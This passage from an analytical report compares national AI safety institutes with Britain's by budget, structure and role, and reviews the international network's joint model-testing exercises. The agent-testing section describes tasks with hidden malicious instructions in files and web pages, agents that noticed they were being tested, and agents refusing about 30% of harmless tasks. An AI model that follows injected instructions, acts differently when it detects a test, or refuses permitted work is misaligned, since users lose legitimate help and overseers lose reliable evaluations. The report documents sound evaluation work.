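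Araujo and colleagues also predicted a second wave of institutes that would focus more on innovation and the benefits of AI. They thought France might start it and that it might appeal to developing countries, including India. The forecast was good for India, whose institute belongs to a programme to build up the AI industry. It was less accurate for France, where INESIA's evaluations had come to focus on national security by the end of 2026. Their guess that Canada would mostly rely on British and American testing has proved fairly accurate.

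Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counted seven institutes besides Britain's, including those of Canada, France and India, and called Britain's the only well-resourced one. India's inclusion shows that announcing an institute can be enough to be counted, because the Indian government still hadn't formally established its institute by November 2025.

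### The five designs beside Britain's

The table compares the arrangements as of December 2026. "None known" means that no public record of one has turned up, though there may be one.

| | Britain | Canada | France | India | Kenya | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Science and technology ministry | Innovation department | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | IndiaAI Mission | Probably the technology envoy's office | Industry department |
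| Legal form | Research body inside the ministry | Office inside the department, with outside partners | No legal personality; four bodies under one name | Not yet formally established | No known founding act | Branch of the department |
| Stated tasks | Evaluations, research, sharing information | Research, testing, guidance | Evaluating models, securing advanced ones, supporting regulation | Research, standards, tests, advice | None published | Testing, tracking risks, helping regulators |
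| Own testing staff | More than 100 technical staff | Researchers at the National Research Council; number unpublished | Staff of the member bodies; number unpublished | None known | Four people named in joint tests | One technical team; number unpublished |
| Access to company models | Voluntary, including some unreleased models | Agreement with Cohere on research and testing | None known | None known | None known | Non-binding memorandum with Anthropic, which doesn't mention unreleased models |
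| Legal powers | None | None | None | None | None | None; a separate regulator is planned |
| Annual budget | About US$65 million (2024) | About US$7.2 million (original funding) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | About US$4.8 million |

Only three of the six budgets can be compared. The British and Canadian figures below use the exchange rates implied by CSIS's conversions in 2024, and the Australian one assumes 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, roughly the rate when the government announced the institute:

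- Canada: C$50 million ÷ 5 years = C$10 million a year; × 0.72 = US$7.2 million.
- Australia: A$29.8 million ÷ 4 years = A$7.45 million a year; × 0.65 = US$4.8 million.
- Britain: £50 million a year × 1.30 = US$65 million.

The British institute therefore had about nine times the Canadian budget and 13 times the Australian one. The British figure is the least certain of the three, because it comes from CSIS's unnamed sources. The Star puts the government's backing at £360 million without giving a period. If that covered the seven years from 2023 to 2030, it would come to about £51 million a year, close to CSIS's figure.

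Britain sets an unusually high standard for comparison. The American institute had US$10 million in 2024–25 and was due to receive about the same in 2026, so Canada's original budget was nearly three quarters of the American one. If Canada's second grant also lasts five years, its institute will have US$14.4 million a year while the two grants overlap, more than the American institute gets, though much of Canada's original funding goes to outside researchers.

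The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, or about US$195,000. At that rate, Australia's whole budget would pay for 25 people, with nothing left for computers, and the C$4.6 million a year that Canada keeps for its office and the National Research Council would pay for 17. CSIS found that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff in 2024, so either country could afford a team of comparable size, especially at lower salaries, but neither could afford one anything like Britain's.

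### What they copied and what they left out

The features the five bodies share are mostly those that were easy to adopt. None has legal powers, and all four that have published their tasks include testing. Canada, India and Australia adopted the British name, and Kenya's team uses it in the network's reports. Most of the hosts are also responsible for promoting technology or industry, as Britain's is.

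The lack of legal powers is weaker evidence of copying than the name. Powers usually require a new law, so a government that had never heard of the British institute would probably have started without them too. But a government could have chosen another name for the same organisation, such as "testing laboratory" or "research programme".

The five mostly left out the large team of well-paid specialists that the British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, called a "startup inside the government". They also didn't make testing unreleased models central to their work from the beginning. Australia came closest, since its department planned to test frontier models in-house, but it had to found the institute before it had an agreement with any of the companies. The specialist team and the early focus on testing seem to have made Britain's institute useful to companies and other governments.

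The later institutes did make real changes, however. Canada added competitive research grants, France joined up existing agencies, and India planned a network of universities and companies. Australia gave one of its four teams the job of working with regulators, which is close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended for Britain in 2024. France's mission of supporting regulation is also similar to that recommendation. But Australian and European law are enough to explain these choices, and the two countries may have arrived at the idea independently.

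No official document on any of the five seems to cite another institute's successes or failures as the reason for a design choice. The briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives "existing resources and partnerships" as the reason for the Canadian structure. If the Australian briefs gave such a reason, it was in the parts the department blacked out.

Australia has the best evidence of direct contact with an earlier institute before or around its decision. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, according to The Star. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped organise the visit, called the British institute a template for others. It is unclear whether Leung came before the November announcement. If Leung did, ministers could have asked someone who had built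 an institute what they should do differently. A later visit could only have influenced how officials worked out the details.

The later entrants have exchanged more since they decided to found their institutes. Canada and Australia signed a memorandum on AI safety collaboration, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Australia's institute, like CIFAR, supports the British Alignment Project, according to the UK government. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share lessons on making their societies more resilient to AI risks. This cooperation could improve the institutes, but it can't explain why governments founded them.

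### Is a cheap design a sign of learning?

The smaller, more distributed designs are, by themselves, very weak evidence of a government's motives, because they fit three explanations about equally well. The generous explanation is that governments learned that a second large laboratory might waste money, since Britain already tests frontier models and gives away its software. But a finance ministry that simply wanted to save money would also have preferred a small office and a few grants, as would a government that cared little about AI safety.

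Canada arranged staff exchanges with Britain before launching its institute, which is weak evidence that it planned to rely on British tests. But it hadn't yet decided whether to seek access to unreleased models itself, and that decision would have affected how much it needed from Britain.

A shortage of money is a plausible reason for Kenya's small effort, but a less convincing one for Canada, which put about 40 times as much into computing power as into its institute in the same budget. Lack of commitment would explain India's delay, but so would the slow progress of the whole IndiaAI Mission. Lack of commitment is least convincing for Australia, because its institute has permanent funding.

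*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single institute for the whole continent, which would build on Kenya's involvement, study risks in the region and test models developed there. Sharing an institute would cost each government far less than founding its own and would bring scarce specialists together, so the cheaper arrangement could also be the most sensible. If Kenya joined such an institute, its small contribution would be no reason to doubt its commitment.

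None of the five governments seems to have published an options paper in which officials compared a British-style laboratory with something smaller, estimated the costs, and explained their choice. Such a paper would be the best evidence of what they learned from the earlier institutes.

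## What did membership of the network bring, and what happened to signatories that stayed out?

When governments joined the network and founded institutes is much easier to establish than why. Of the five countries, only Canada had an institute when the network launched on 21 November 2024, and it was nine days old. France joined as a founding member and announced INESIA ten weeks later. Australia also joined at the start but took another year to announce its institute. Kenya joined without a known institute and has never announced one. India announced its institute in January 2025 and has stayed outside the network.

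### Did they have testers before they had institutes?

Three governments joined before they had an institute, which seems to favour emulation, but some of them already had people who could test AI. CSIS noted that two French bodies, LNE and Inria, announced a programme in May 2024 to develop tests for general-purpose models, six months before France joined. Australia used Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm, for the network's tests in several languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Only Kenya seems to have joined without any visible capacity to test AI.

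Canada's government set aside money for its institute in April 2024, before anyone had announced a network, so it can't have founded the institute to gain entry. The timing proves little else about its motives, and ministers may still have picked the launch date with the San Francisco meeting in mind.

The order of events in India is the hardest to interpret because the dates fit two explanations. India might have wanted an institute and had no interest in the network, or it might have hoped that announcing an institute would earn it an invitation.

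Members' work after joining is better evidence of what membership brought. The network has published three joint testing exercises, all mainly about how to test AI rather than which models are safe.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on the same three public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). One contained school maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text didn't answer. The third tested the model in 14 languages. The testers knew that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish good models, but they wanted to compare their methods.

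On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but it scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams shared their code and traced the gap to the limit on how much the model could write and the way the software extracted its final answer. A correct calculation got no mark if the model ran out of space before finishing or the software couldn't find the answer. After the teams fixed this, the model's score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%. It scored 94.8% in Britain's.

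The gap in reading comprehension came from legitimate choices. The institutes used a score called F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's answer that matches the reference answer, with recall (R), the share of the reference answer that the model gives:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the reference answer is "France" and the model answers "in northern France", one of the model's three words matches, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.5, although the model understood the text. Telling the model to answer briefly could raise its score without improving its reading comprehension.

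The model scored 82.7 when the Americans gave it detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's, which both used basic instructions. All three scores are correct, but a minister who saw only one could get a misleading impression of the model.

It is unknown which later entrants, if any, contributed to this exercise.

### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

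All four later entrants in the network took part in the second exercise, which the members presented at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the language tests, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests.

The language tests covered ten languages and two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The full set had 699 prompts per language, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. People who knew each language marked the answers. Vij and colleagues report that, on average, 85.1% of answers from one model and 73.7% from the other were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to bypass them. Privacy was an exception, with English scoring about 8 percentage points below the best other language for one model and 14 below it for the other.

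The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often because a warning at the start of a harmful answer led it to mark the answer as safe.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the summary for the summit, said these errors were especially common in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. But in the full report, Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15%, so a lack of training data can't be the whole explanation.

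The Canadian team found a subtler problem with a prompt meant to test respect for copyright, which involved T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". Copyright in Eliot's work had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a request that might be improper elsewhere was harmless there. Translating a test is therefore not enough to make it valid in another country.

For the cybersecurity tests, Britain ran Mistral Large on a public benchmark and on one that France had developed. The model attempted each of the public benchmark's 40 tasks ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. It also attempted each of the French benchmark's 13,000 prompts ten times, for a total of 130,000. The summary gives no success rates. Its main lesson was that the members spent less time reconciling results than in the first exercise because they had agreed on prompts and software in advance.

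### Agents that failed in two ways

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity.

Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file or web page containing hidden malicious instructions. A third kind was harmless but easy to do unsafely, such as sending information to one of two people with the same name. The agents' tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

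*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. These rates are far below those for conversation in the second exercise. Agents failed a task if they behaved dangerously, but also if they refused a harmless request or couldn't operate a tool, so the rates don't show that most failures were dangerous. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks. A more competent agent might pass more of the harmless tasks while doing more damage in the malicious ones.

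The sample was also small. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, the margin of error on a pass rate of 46% would be about 8 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.078

Small differences between languages therefore mean little, especially since the results came from a single run. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, at least seven times in English, which makes the results a less reliable guide to how agents behave with real accounts.

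AI judges did worse than in the conversation tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one judge disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of tasks and the other on 28%. Kiswahili was among the languages with the most disagreement, although in February it had been among the four with the least. An AI judge may therefore work for one kind of test in a language but fail for another.

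Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on public cybersecurity benchmarks under different settings. Raising the limit on the text an agent could use from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Faults in the test computers were found in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. A government that relied on such scores might underestimate a model's danger.

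### Who ran the tests?

Adan and colleagues recorded each member's role in the exercises. The later entrants did quite different work:

| | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Translated prompts and marked answers in Cantonese and Farsi | Translated tasks and marked results in Farsi; analysed cybersecurity transcripts |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark; marked answers in French | Supplied fraud tasks; ran the tests on another model; rewrote the AI judge's instructions |
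| Kenya | Marked answers in Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks; marked results in Kiswahili; analysed cybersecurity transcripts |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cybersecurity tests; checked the marking in English |

France changed the method the most. Under the original instructions, the AI judge had to work out whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew. The French team removed that question and added one about whether the agent's tools had failed, which helps distinguish incompetence from caution. It then ran the whole benchmark on a model it hosted itself.

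Australia had 14 credited contributors to the third exercise, more than any other member, including the two members that led it. Its government didn't announce an institute until four months later.

Membership doesn't seem to have brought access to unreleased models. The first two exercises used open models that anyone could download. The third included a closed model, but neither account of the exercise describes it as unreleased.

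### From joint tests to shared guidance

The network has mostly produced written work in 2026. In February it published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state what a test is for, publish enough for others to repeat it, read transcripts to catch errors, report uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures. Most of these points follow directly from the three exercises.

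According to the AI Security Institute, the members and companies hadn't settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, and they disagreed about how flexible report templates should be. They also hadn't worked out how to test a whole product as well as the model inside it, what to test first when money is short, or what to keep secret.

In July the network completed its first guidance for independent evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It offers a sensible answer to the 2024 disagreement over reading comprehension. Evaluators should score every model's answers in the same way, but they may prompt each model differently to find out the best it can do. The guidance also tells them to check automated marking against human marking on a representative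 sample, which the second and third exercises had shown to be necessary.

The guidance covers only automated tests that somebody else has already designed. It doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, attacking safeguards, or studying how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other publications, although the network's largest exercise had dealt with them a year earlier. The members plan to turn to agents next. For now, a new institute could use the guidance to run a competent basic test, but would need other help for much of the work that made the British institute useful.

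The Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes and the EU's AI Office also wrote posts about evaluation for the network, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* In its post, the Canadian institute argues for openness about methods, except where details would help people misuse a model or let developers train on the test. The French institute advises evaluators with little money to first identify the decision a test should inform, and to start with a cheap version of the test, according to the AI Security Institute's summary.

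These were small pieces of work, but the Canadian post was the institute's first. INESIA published its piece more than four months before the technical report that Boursorama called its first work. Membership therefore seems to have led both institutes to publish under their own names earlier than they otherwise would have.

Joint testing has continued among fewer countries. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up the third exercise by testing whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, without an attack. None of the later entrants was a partner in that test.

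### Germany and Italy

Nine of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement, all but Germany and Italy, became founding members of the network. Of the 17 other countries that joined the ministerial statement the next day, only Kenya became a member. This is weak evidence that governments felt bound by the Seoul Statement, because the Americans organised the network around its signatories, and the pattern may mostly reflect whom they invited.

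Neither government seems to have said whether it declined a place or never received an offer, so "stayed out" may make the outcome sound more deliberate than it was.

Germany decided in June 2026 to found an institute, but Italy doesn't seem to have announced one. Italy's AI law of September 2025 divides the supervision of AI between two existing bodies, the national cybersecurity agency and the Agency for Digital Italy. This is regulatory work and doesn't require either body to test frontier models.

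Germany and Italy could rely partly on the EU's AI Office, which has both regulatory duties and practical experience of testing. It was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Either government could reasonably have questioned what a national institute would add.

The EU's AI Office helps to explain why Germany and Italy could wait, but France had the same office and still wanted its own institute. One good reason for a national institute is that the AI Act leaves national security to the member states, and a government may not want the EU to run its most sensitive tests. But this was just as true for Germany and Italy. The main difference in 2024 was that France was about to host a summit, which supports the view that standing affected when it acted.

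The two countries don't seem to have lost much by waiting. Anyone can read the network's guidance and use its language tests, and the British testing software is free. Germany's new institute can therefore start with the lessons of three exercises that Germany did not contribute to as a member. But Germany missed the practice of running them and had no say in the guidance.

Germany's case also shows that a government can found an institute without first joining the network, even if a wish to join influenced the decision. Comparing three EU countries can't show much more, particularly when Germany's institute is so new.

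### Does taking part build national capacity?

The exercises provide some support for the idea that a government may join a group for prestige and then learn from the other members. Between February and July 2025, France went from supplying a benchmark to running a whole test with its own changes, and Kenya's role also grew. Members also learned details that are hard to get from a published report, such as how a minor setting can lower a model's score by 6 percentage points.

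Adan and colleagues doubt that this is independent capacity. They argue that an evaluator needs freedom to choose methods and publish findings, the means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep going. The countries that led the exercises mostly controlled the first two. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs. A few people who have marked answers for Singapore can't necessarily plan a test, obtain the model and defend the result to a company's lawyers.

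This objection is strong for Kenya but weaker for the other three. Canada has plenty of researchers who can run a model, so it probably chose not to. France and Australia did run models, but they already had laboratories to build on. The network seems to have helped most where a country already had testers. That isn't what its founders promised in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), where they hoped to "increase the capacity for a diverse range of actors" to take part in AI safety.

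To close this gap, IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggested joint funding to help members without resources take part in working groups. Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. Their proposal would take up the leading institutes' time and probably make the exercises slower and messier. But Kenya would learn more by running ten tasks itself, even badly, and finding out what went wrong than by sending them to Singapore.

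Australia is the best example of a country that joined the network first and built an institute later. Its researchers had run tests in two exercises before the government announced the institute, which now has its own technical specialists and works with CSIRO, according to Australia's AI Safety Institute. That experience probably made the institute easier to staff and improved its early work. It is less likely to be why the government founded the institute, since ministers had stronger domestic reasons and didn't mention the tests when they explained the decision.
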